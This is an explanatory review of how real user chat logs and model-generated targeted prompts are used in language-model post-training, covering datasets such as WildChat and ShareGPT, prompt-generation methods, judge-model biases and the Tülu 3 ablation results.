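# Real User Queries and Targeted Synthetic Prompts in Post-Training: Which Skills Each Improves

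## The two kinds of prompt and how they are used in training

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer a question. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on prompts, the requests a user might type. Each prompt comes with something to learn from, such as a good response or a way to score responses. A full post-training recipe needs hundreds of thousands of prompts, which developers get from two main sources. Real user prompts come from logs of what people typed to a chatbot for their own purposes. Targeted synthetic prompts are written by a model, and each is meant to exercise one named skill, such as algebra or keeping to a word limit.

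Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tülu 3*, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, that targeted prompts improve core skills while real queries improve general chat. How far to believe this depends on what a training stage does with a prompt, what the logs of user queries contain, and what the benchmarks measure.

### What a prompt does at each stage

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each prompt comes with a finished response, which the model learns to reproduce word by word. The prompt usually serves only as context. For example, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post by university researchers announcing an early open chatbot, describes computing the training error only on the chatbot's side of the conversation. The model therefore practises giving the supplied responses in the situations the prompts present.

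Preference tuning uses two responses to each prompt, a better one and a worse one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x, a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, it adjusts the model to maximise

log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model drifts from the copy. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline.

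Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no ready-made response, because the model answers the prompt itself and receives a score. The score comes either from a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers people or judges prefer) or from a program that checks the answer. Lambert and colleagues use a program, and give a fixed reward for a verified answer and nothing otherwise. This method requires prompts whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic problems with known solutions. A request for help with a wedding speech would need a reward model instead.

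Training can use the same prompt in more than one stage. Tülu 3 uses 939,344 prompts for SFT and 425,145 for preference tuning, and each total includes 100,000 real user prompts.

### Where real prompts come from

Three collections supply most of the real prompts in open research.

ShareGPT was a website where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. LMSYS collected about 70,000 of these to train Vicuna but did not release them, so later researchers have mostly used a community copy. The conversations are somewhat filtered, because users posted only those they thought worth sharing. Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT because these users had not agreed to have their text used for training.

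The second collection, also from LMSYS, is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It contains a million conversations from the group's free website, where visitors between April and August 2023 could talk to any of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors consented through the site's terms of use. Nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default model. The responses are therefore mostly weak by later standards, and Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts and having better models answer them again. They sorted a sample of the English prompts into 20 topic clusters, of which five concerned coding and software and three were unsafe material.

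Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to anyone who let them publish the conversation. Users had to accept an agreement and then confirm again before chatting. By May 2024, the collection had 1,039,785 public conversations. They classified a sample of 1,000 and found that 61.9% asked for general assistance or creative writing, compared with 6.7% for coding and 6.1% for mathematics.

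They also measured the three collections with the same tools:

| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average length of a user message, in tokens | 94 | 70 | 296 |
| Share of exchanges in English | 92% | 78% | 53% |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flags | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

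Many real prompts are short, but their lengths vary widely. WildChat prompts average 296 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a standard deviation above 1,600. This spread is consistent with many users asking one-line questions and some pasting in whole documents.

Vagueness is a more consistent flaw. One WildChat user wrote only "make a ceer model paragraph", and Zhao and colleagues note that such prompts often need a second exchange before the chatbot can help. Repetition is another. Two of the 20 clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain many prompts built on a single template, probably sent by scripts. In WildChat, 211 users pasted the same jailbreak text (a prompt meant to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules) 3,903 times. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for browsing these logs, shows a cluster of WildChat requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

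Real user queries also contain toxic and private text. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked the disputed cases by hand and found that most were toxic, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. They also used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in about ten languages, though such software misses some of them.

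The people who wrote the prompts are an unusual sample of users. Zheng and colleagues say that most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the site's conversations as evaluation sessions. WildChat required no account, which suited people who wanted to keep their use private. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that it may also have drawn users with low incomes or from countries that ban ChatGPT.

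Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measure the skew by comparing WildChat's larger successor, WildChat-4.8M, with Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot requests over that period, and from 32% to 17% of WildChat requests over WildChat's own study period. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. After August 2024, so much of WildChat consisted of identical templates, apparently from people using the free chatbot as a programming interface, that Hicke and Tomlinson dropped those months from their main analysis. In this literature, "real" prompts are those that reached a live chatbot from outside, and they aren't necessarily typical.

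### How developers make targeted prompts

The oldest of the common methods starts from seed examples. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks by hand. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six of their own and two it had generated earlier, and asked for more. They kept a new instruction only if its wording did not overlap too much with any already in the pool, and ended up with 52,445 instructions. Their seeds covered many kinds of tasks, but a developer can get prompts for one skill by choosing seeds that exercise it. Given the seeds "Reply in exactly three sentences" and "Answer without using the letter e", a model might write "Describe a glacier in four sentences, none longer than ten words."

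Early synthetic data was of poor quality. In a sample of 200 instructions from Self-Instruct, 92% described a valid task but only 58% came with an acceptable answer. Self-Instruct generated its data with GPT-3 in 2022, and later projects use far stronger models.

A second method rewrites an existing task to make it harder. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced this method, called Evol-Instruct. It picks one of six operations at random for each task. Five make the task more demanding, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and the sixth asks for a new and rarer task in the same field. The rewriting model may add only 10 to 20 words at a time, because suddenly introducing many very hard tasks would harm the trained model. For example, "Sort a list of names by length" might become "Sort a list of names by length without a built-in sort function, and keep names of equal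 length in their original order." The pipeline discards rewrites that add nothing, and those that get a short reply containing "sorry", since that usually means the model could not answer. Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000. The argument for this method is that people mostly write easy prompts, a pattern *WizardLM* reports in ShareGPT.

Developers later began putting a persona, a short description of a person, in front of each request for a prompt. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built a collection of a billion personas in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. A model asked to write a school maths problem from a beekeeper's viewpoint might produce "Ana fills 48 jars of honey, sells three quarters of them at $6 each and pays $30 for her stall. How much does she take home?" With a night nurse's viewpoint, it would write a different problem, perhaps about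 doses. Lambert and colleagues used about 250,000 personas to generate maths, coding and instruction-following prompts.

Such tricks are necessary because a model given the same request many times repeats itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text it is given. If each call contains only the same request, the probabilities are the same each time, and the model has no record of its earlier answers to help it avoid repeating them. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked a small GPT-5 model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was only 4% for sustainable packaging ideas, so the problem depends heavily on the subject. Lingo and Chhajer argue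 that making word choice more random varies the wording more than the ideas. A persona works differently, because it changes the text that the probabilities depend on.

Post-training itself may make this worse. Most convenient generators are preference-tuned chat models, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work which found that variety survives SFT but drops during preference tuning. However, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites a study in which preference-tuned models could beat models without preference tuning when judged on quality as well as variety.

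### The benchmarks and their judges

Most of the experiments on prompt sources report some subset of the same seven tests.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | How it earns its score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Answer 805 open-ended requests | A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo; the score is the share of wins |
| WildBench | Answer difficult requests from WildChat users | A judge model grades the answers with a checklist for each task |
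| IFEval | Obey constraints of 25 kinds, such as an exact number of paragraphs | A program checks each constraint |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | The final number must match |
| MATH | Solve competition problems | The final answer must match |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions | The code must pass tests |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Share correct |

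The first two are chat benchmarks, and both are scored by a judge model. Judges tend to favour long answers, and answers with headings, bullet points and bold type, even when the content is no better. AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled version, which estimates how much of the judge's preference is due to the difference in length and reports the win rate expected if the two answers were equally long. It does not correct for formatting. *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) uses the length-controlled version but still pairs judged tests with tests that have a right answer, because earlier work had found biases in judges. Judges can also miss plain errors. LMSYS noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 was not good at grading mathematics and code.

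A chat score can therefore change a lot without similar changes in other scores. During preference tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 86.2 to 83.9 on HumanEval. Some of the AlpacaEval gain surely reflects better conversation, but some may come from a closer match to what the judge rates highly, and the score doesn't separate the two.

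Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 WildChat conversations for WildBench, so its test questions come from the same unusual group of users as the WildChat training prompts. A model trained on WildChat therefore has an advantage on WildBench that it might not have with the average Copilot user.

### What else changes when the prompts change

The main difficulty in this subject is that changing the prompt source nearly always changes other things too. In Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, for example, GPT-4 answered the 100,000 WildChat prompts, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the roughly 285,000 persona prompts. The WildChat prompts are mostly for writing and general help, and the persona prompts are all for mathematics, code or precise instructions. Removing either set and retraining therefore changes the response model, the topic, the quantity and very likely the difficulty, as well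 as the prompt source.

The choice of response model matters most for chat scores, because SFT teaches a model to copy the length and layout of the responses, and a judge may then reward those features. Feuer and Hegde kept the prompts fixed and got AlpacaEval 2 scores from 13 to 41 by changing which model answered them.

Two sets of training conversations from the same website can still differ in several ways that might affect the results. Zheng and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on 45,000 conversations between a site's users and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by user votes. The first copy scored 47.7 on MMLU and 6.03 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of ten. The second scored 45.0 and 5.86. They attribute the difference to the open models' weaker answers, which is plausible. But the first set also contained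 33 million tokens, compared with 19 million in the second, and people who chose to talk to GPT-4 may have asked it harder questions.

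## Early comparisons of shared ChatGPT conversations and generated task data (2023)

In the spring of 2023, several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of pretrained models from Meta, on ChatGPT's output and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. LMSYS, for example, estimated that its model Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Three studies from that year examined the effects of this training and, in the process, compared real conversations with data made for particular tasks.

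A developer in 2026 could not use these results to choose a dataset, because all three experiments used LLaMA 13B, which solved about one in seven GSM8K word problems before fine-tuning, and trained it only with SFT. But they reported that chat data and skill data improve different skills more than a year before Tülu 3, and they have most of the same confounds as later work.

### ShareGPT conversations and a factual test

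Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built two training sets from ChatGPT's output. They designed the larger one, ShareGPT-Mix, to train models to imitate ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks. It held about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord, and about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's. In a hand review of 50 ShareGPT queries, 31% were requests for a piece of text, 16% for code and 16% for an answer to a general question.

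The smaller set, NQ-synthetic, targeted a single test, Natural Questions (NQ), which consists of short factual questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-answer pairs from the NQ validation set. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of these at random and asked for more pairs of the same kind, with answers of "just a few words", which produced about 6,000 pairs. ChatGPT supplied the responses in both sets, so a change of response model does not explain the results, though it could in many later comparisons.

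The trained models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the answers from the best ShareGPT-Mix model as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Yet the same training on ShareGPT-Mix lowered accuracy on NQ, from 17 to 10 for LLaMA 7B and from 20 to 15 for LLaMA 13B. Training on the 6,000 generated questions raised it to 22 and 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. ShareGPT-Mix did not improve MMLU or HumanEval scores either. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more conversations did not.

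To explain why the crowd workers noticed so little of this, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit for similarity.

| | LLaMA, no fine-tuning | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
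| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

For example, when asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE (both are reinforcement learning methods), the fine-tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer had the same structure, but the content of the fine-tuned model's answer was completely wrong.

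Gudibande and colleagues conclude that raters without expertise or much time rewarded confident presentation and missed the errors. GPT-4, which they also used as a judge, showed the same trends. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by showing raters the same content in two styles. They had also removed coding prompts from the 255 because crowd workers could not review them reliably. And many chat requests don't depend on obscure facts. A model could write a good birthday message without knowing who played the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-0*, which is one of the ten seed questions. So the high chat rating and the low NQ score could both be accurate.

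### What the Natural Questions scores measure

Some of the difference between 10 and 22 may come from answer format rather than knowledge. NQ scores answers by exact match, so an answer must match one on an accepted list, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. If the accepted answer is "1995", the sentence "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" is marked wrong.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the size of this effect on 301 NQ questions. With no examples in the prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match, but human judges accepted 71.4% of its answers. With 64 example questions and answers, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% with the judges. The examples therefore raised the exact-match score by 21 points but the share of answers judged correct by only about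 4. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) similarly found that string matching ranked systems in a different order from human judges. Answer format alone can produce changes much larger than the falls of 5 and 7 points after training on ShareGPT-Mix.

Gudibande and colleagues tried to keep answers short by giving three examples in the test prompt and telling the model to use "only one to two words at most". (A caption describes the same scores as zero-shot, meaning with no examples, so the set-up is unclear.) A model just trained on tens of thousands of long conversations may still give longer answers, and they report no human check of the answers that failed to match. They suspect a tension between conversational training data and the format of the benchmarks.

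NQ-synthetic had the advantage of closely matching the test. Its questions copied the benchmark's lowercase style, and its answers were as short as the test required. One of the ten seed examples used to generate the data was also one of the three examples in the test prompt, with the same misspelling, "millionare". Ten seeds were too few to leak many answers, but they showed ChatGPT what kind of question and answer to produce.

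The 6,000 generated questions are also unlikely to have taught LLaMA many of the facts it needed to answer thousands of different test questions. Some may have overlapped with the test, since ChatGPT could have seen NQ in its own training and Gudibande and colleagues don't describe checking for this. More likely, LLaMA had learned the facts in pretraining, and the generated questions taught it to state them in the form the test accepts. That improvement is useful to a developer who wants short factual answers, but it would be a mistake to call it added knowledge.

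Gudibande and colleagues also report no chat ratings for the NQ-synthetic models, so their experiment shows that targeted prompts beat conversations on the targeted test, but it doesn't measure how much chat quality a developer would give up.

The results were different for a second skill, summarization. The conference version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added a test of news summaries, scored by the words they share with a reference summary. Training on ShareGPT-Mix raised LLaMA 7B's score from 22.1 to 28.7, and training on 200,000 ChatGPT summaries of Reddit posts raised it to 29.2. LLaMA 13B scored 27.3 before fine-tuning, 30.7 after training on ShareGPT-Mix and 33.6 after training on the summaries. The gain from general conversations was thus nearly as large as the gain from targeted summaries for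 the 7B model, and about half as large for the 13B model.

The conference version still states that ShareGPT-Mix improved none of the benchmarks, but these scores contradict that. The results may differ because a news article already contains the facts needed to summarize it, while an NQ question requires the model to recall them. The Reddit posts are also real text, so this part of the experiment compares two kinds of real input rather than real and synthetic prompts.

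### A dozen datasets on one base model

In June 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper that introduced the first Tülu models. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 13B on each of 12 datasets and ran the same tests on every copy. The table gives the most relevant rows. BBH is a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA consists of questions in 11 languages about a supplied passage. For HumanEval, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. AlpacaEval here is the first version, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so the scores are not comparable with AlpacaEval 2 scores.

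| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| SuperNI: existing language tasks | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2: existing language tasks | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT: tasks with written-out reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Code-Alpaca: generated coding tasks | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
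| Alpaca: generated general tasks | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca: same prompts, GPT-4 responses | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mix of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Among the single datasets, Flan V2 did best on MMLU, CoT on both reasoning tests, SuperNI on TyDiQA, GPT4-Alpaca on HumanEval and ShareGPT on chat. The task collections did very poorly on chat, where a model trained on Flan V2 beat text-davinci-003 on only 3.2% of requests. Tülu 3 later described the same pattern, but these results are weak evidence about synthetic prompts because researchers assembled Flan V2, SuperNI and CoT from existing datasets, with instructions or reasoning that people wrote.

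Code-Alpaca is the only one of the twelve datasets that consists of targeted synthetic prompts, and its result depends on the number of attempts allowed. With ten attempts per problem, it did no better than ShareGPT and worse than GPT4-Alpaca. With one attempt, it scored 21.3, compared with 16.1 for ShareGPT, 15.1 for GPT4-Alpaca and 16.2 for the untrained model. Targeted prompts therefore improved the model's first try at a program, which is what most users see, while the conversations did not.

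ShareGPT had the best average of any single dataset, and it scored highest on AlpacaEval at every model size where Wang and colleagues tried it. It also nearly doubled LLaMA 13B's GSM8K score, a gain of 12.5 points, but LLaMA 7B did not improve (10.0 before, 9.5 after). The tests used only 200 GSM8K questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 13B gain is probably more than noise. The MMLU gain was 7.0 points with no examples in the prompt but only 1.3 with five, so most of it seems to come from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which the model can also learn from the examples.

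The two Alpaca rows suggest that ShareGPT's chat score came largely from its responses rather than its real prompts. Both rows use the same 52,000 generated prompts, but Alpaca's responses came from text-davinci-003 and GPT4-Alpaca's from GPT-4. Changing the response model raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.9 to 63.1. ShareGPT scored only 7.4 points higher than GPT4-Alpaca, with three times as many examples and responses more than twice as long on average. Feuer and Hegde later showed the same effect with real prompts, as the student model picked up the response model's style. However, GPT4-Alpaca scored 7.6 points lower than Alpaca on TyDiQA, perhaps because that test compares the words of an answer with a short reference, and GPT-4's responses are longer.

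The judge's preferences also matter here. Across the 13B models, AlpacaEval scores correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more distinct tokens, and its win rates explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's. Their human evaluation gives some reason to doubt that higher scores meant better answers, although longer and more varied answers may often be better. A 65B model trained only on human-written datasets scored lower than the 7B Tülu model on AlpacaEval (43.4 against 48.6), but expert readers found its answers acceptable more often.

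At 13B, a mix of seven datasets, with ShareGPT making up about a third of the examples, gave the best average. It matched CoT on GSM8K and slightly beat Code-Alpaca on HumanEval, but scored 14 points lower on chat than ShareGPT alone. The case for mixing is weaker at 65B. The mix and ShareGPT alone tied on GSM8K at 59.0 and had almost equal averages (56.7 and 56.3), while ShareGPT led on chat by 73.6 to 61.8. The main benefit of the mix at 65B was avoiding a drop on TyDiQA, where training on ShareGPT alone lowered the model's score by 25 points.

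Wang and colleagues' GSM8K result is hard to reconcile with that of Gudibande and colleagues, who found no gain on the same test from training on similar conversations. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, may partly explain the difference. Gudibande and colleagues report a rate of 0.002, a hundred times the 0.00002 that Wang and colleagues used for LLaMA 13B. If 0.002 is not a misprint, such large updates could have damaged what LLaMA had already learned.

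Gudibande and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 updates. At 32 examples per update, the 6,000 generated questions allow at most 188 updates, so training on them would have stopped before the rate reached a fifth of its peak. The full 150 million tokens of ShareGPT-Mix take about 2,300 updates, enough to reach the peak. If both runs used the settings in the paper, some of ShareGPT-Mix's damage to the NQ score may have come from the higher learning rate and not from the conversations themselves.

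### A comparison at similar sizes

The datasets that Wang and colleagues compared ranged from 15,000 to 210,000 examples. A survey of language models from the same year included a smaller experiment with datasets of more similar size. The experiment fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on 80,000 examples from the Flan task collection, 63,000 ShareGPT conversations, or the 82,000 examples of Self-Instruct. ChatGPT judged chat ability by comparing each model's answers with those of the Self-Instruct model of the same size, so the Self-Instruct models have no chat score of their own.

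| Training data | Chat win rate, 7B / 13B | MMLU, 7B / 13B | BBH, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan tasks | 23.8 / 22.1 | 38.6 / 34.1 | 32.8 / 34.1 |
| ShareGPT | 81.3 / 77.1 | 38.1 / 47.5 | 27.7 / 33.8 |
| Self-Instruct | – | 37.5 / 36.7 | 29.8 / 25.4 |
| All three | 70.0 / 69.5 | 43.7 / 43.5 | 29.7 / 31.2 |
| Self-Instruct, rewritten to cover more topics | 81.6 / 78.9 | 38.0 / 45.0 | 30.0 / 36.4 |

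The survey concludes that task data suits question answering and ShareGPT suits chat. The table clearly supports the claim about chat, but the claim about question answering rests mostly on BBH at 7B. On MMLU, the three sources are about a point apart at 7B, and ShareGPT beats the task data by 13 points at 13B. Oddly, the Flan score on MMLU falls from 7B to 13B, where it is far below the 50.6 that Wang and colleagues got from a Flan sample on LLaMA 13B. Something other than the choice of prompts must explain the low 13B score.

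Adding the other two sources to ShareGPT again lowered chat quality by 8 to 11 points. It raised MMLU scores at 7B but lowered them at 13B.

For the last row of the table, the survey used ChatGPT to rewrite the Self-Instruct prompts to cover 293 topics. The 70,000 synthetic examples taken from this set matched ShareGPT on chat at both sizes, so real prompts were evidently not necessary for a good chat score, at least with ChatGPT as judge. But the original Self-Instruct data came from GPT-3, so the rewriting introduced a much stronger model as well as more topics, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

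### Whether chat data teaches only style

Gudibande and colleagues concluded more generally that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way of getting it to use them. ShareGPT-Mix was roughly a thousand times smaller than LLaMA's pretraining data, so it could pass on ChatGPT's style but not the much larger body of knowledge behind it. They also warned, crediting John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that if the training responses state facts the model doesn't know, the model learns to guess, giving a confident answer whether or not it knows one.

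Wang and colleagues replied that imitation could still bring large gains if the data covered a wide enough range of skills, because their twelve datasets had such different effects. Both they and Gudibande and colleagues found that training data resembling a test improves the score on it, but the two papers differ over whether anyone could cover enough skills to matter. Gudibande and colleagues thought it would take an enormous collection. The hundreds of thousands of persona prompts in Tülu 3 are, in effect, an attempt to achieve that coverage one skill at a time.

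Wang and colleagues also found that training LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT raised its share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, from about a quarter to 60%. This seems to count against the view that ShareGPT teaches only style. But ChatGPT's cautious manner could account for some of the gain, because a model that hedges repeats fewer myths.

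*Imprinting (2026)*, a paper on how behaviour passes from one model to another, still cites Gudibande and colleagues for the narrower claim that imitating a model's outputs does not necessarily recover its abilities. There is less support for the broader claim that post-training as a whole is superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment (2025)* added only the superficial part of post-training to a base model and found that it still performed worse than the fully trained version, particularly on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

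Part of the trouble is that nobody had defined "style" or "knowledge" precisely enough to test the claim. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that one can at least estimate. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help:

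C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P_θ a program that can use them. The program's length includes any training data or new weights it carries. No one can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers search for short programs and report upper limits. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Reaching a pretrained model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but after post-training, a far shorter program reached the same score. Post-training thus greatly shortens the program needed to use abilities the model already has. These include mathematical ability, so "style" is too narrow a word for what post-training makes easier to reach.

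Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, distinguish accuracy, the chance of a right answer on one attempt, from capability, which is whether a right answer appears in many attempts, typically 256. When they trained a small model on a stronger model's solutions, using only questions the small model could already solve some of the time, its accuracy rose but its capability did not meaningfully improve. A model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 responses from R1 improved on both, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in the responses, though that training set was also broader. NQ scores a single attempt, so LLaMA 13B's rise from 20 to 27 with generated questions is a gain in accuracy. It does not show whether the model could answer any question that was previously beyond it.

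## Removing each source in turn: the Tülu 3 fine-tuning experiments

Most of the 2023 comparisons trained a model on one dataset at a time, but developers who already have a large data mix need to know what each dataset adds to the rest. They usually measure this with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the mix, retrain the model and compare the scores. Lambert and colleagues ran ablations on the fine-tuning mix of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. One run left out the real prompts and another left out the persona prompts. These two runs are the main evidence for the claim that real queries improve general chat and targeted prompts improve core skills.

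### The mix

The fine-tuning mix has 939,344 prompts, which fall into seven groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Prompts | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 219,940 persona prompts; 114,312 from two public collections |
| Coding | 142,275 | 34,999 persona prompts; 107,276 from a public collection |
| General chat | 116,872 | 100,000 from WildChat; nearly all the rest written by volunteers and paid writers |
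| Safety | 110,983 | Mostly generated by models |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | Existing task collections, including Flan V2 |
| Other languages | 100,000 | Written by volunteers |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | All persona prompts |

WildChat supplies about 11% of the prompts, and the persona method supplies 30%. WildChat makes up most of the general chat data, so removing it leaves fewer than 17,000 general chat prompts. Removing the persona data leaves no prompts for precise instruction following, but 114,312 for mathematics and 107,276 for coding.

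Many of those remaining prompts are also synthetic and targeted. The public coding collection uses Evol-Instruct, the rewriting method from *WizardLM*, and one of the two mathematics collections consists of problems that a large Llama model wrote by varying existing ones. The persona ablation therefore measures only what one method of making targeted prompts adds to several others, not the value of targeted prompts as a whole.

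A source's share of the training also depends on the length of its answers. Lambert and colleagues add up the training error over every token in a batch, so a 600-token answer counts 60 times as much as a 10-token one. WildChat conversations often contain several long answers from GPT-4, while many Flan answers are only a few words, so WildChat's influence on the model was probably greater than its 11% share of the prompts.

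Lambert and colleagues first built a separate training mix for each skill. For mathematics, for example, they chose the combination of datasets that gave the best mathematics scores, ignoring all other tests, to get a rough upper limit for that skill. They then merged the best mixes and adjusted the result over several rounds, adding or removing datasets when a skill lagged and taking smaller samples of very large datasets. They also discarded any training set that overlapped with more than 2% of their evaluation suite.

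This procedure tends to keep datasets that raise the benchmark scores, so most removals from the finished mix should lower those scores at least a little. A small drop in the average is therefore weak evidence of whether a dataset would help in another mix.

### From a persona to a training example

To create each mathematics or coding prompt, Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o one of their 250,000 personas and asked for a problem specific to that person. They didn't give it any example problems. In one example, the persona is "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks" and the instruction is "create a coding problem".

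GPT-4o might respond with "Write a Python function that takes a list of training losses and returns the first epoch after which the loss fails to improve for three epochs in a row." Given a pastry chef's persona, it might write a request for a function that scales a recipe to the number of eggs in the fridge.

Separate requests produced the responses. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step solutions to the mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. Lambert and colleagues say these two models gave the best responses.

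The mathematics prompts consist of about 150,000 advanced problems, 50,000 grade-school word problems and 20,000 algebra problems. The first two sets are named after the MATH and GSM8K benchmarks. The coding prompts are requests for Python programs that a beginner or intermediate programmer could write, which is close to what HumanEval tests. The instruction-following prompts use the same personas, with added constraints that a program can check.

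### What fell and what rose

The table gives the results of all four ablations on the 8B model, measured after fine-tuning and before preference tuning. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with stricter tests. DROP's questions are about a passage and often require counting or arithmetic. PopQA's questions are about little-known people and things. The safety score averages several tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

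| Test | Full mix | No WildChat | No persona data | No mathematics data | No safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 64.1 | 76.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 31.8 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 79.6 |
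| BBH | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.3 |
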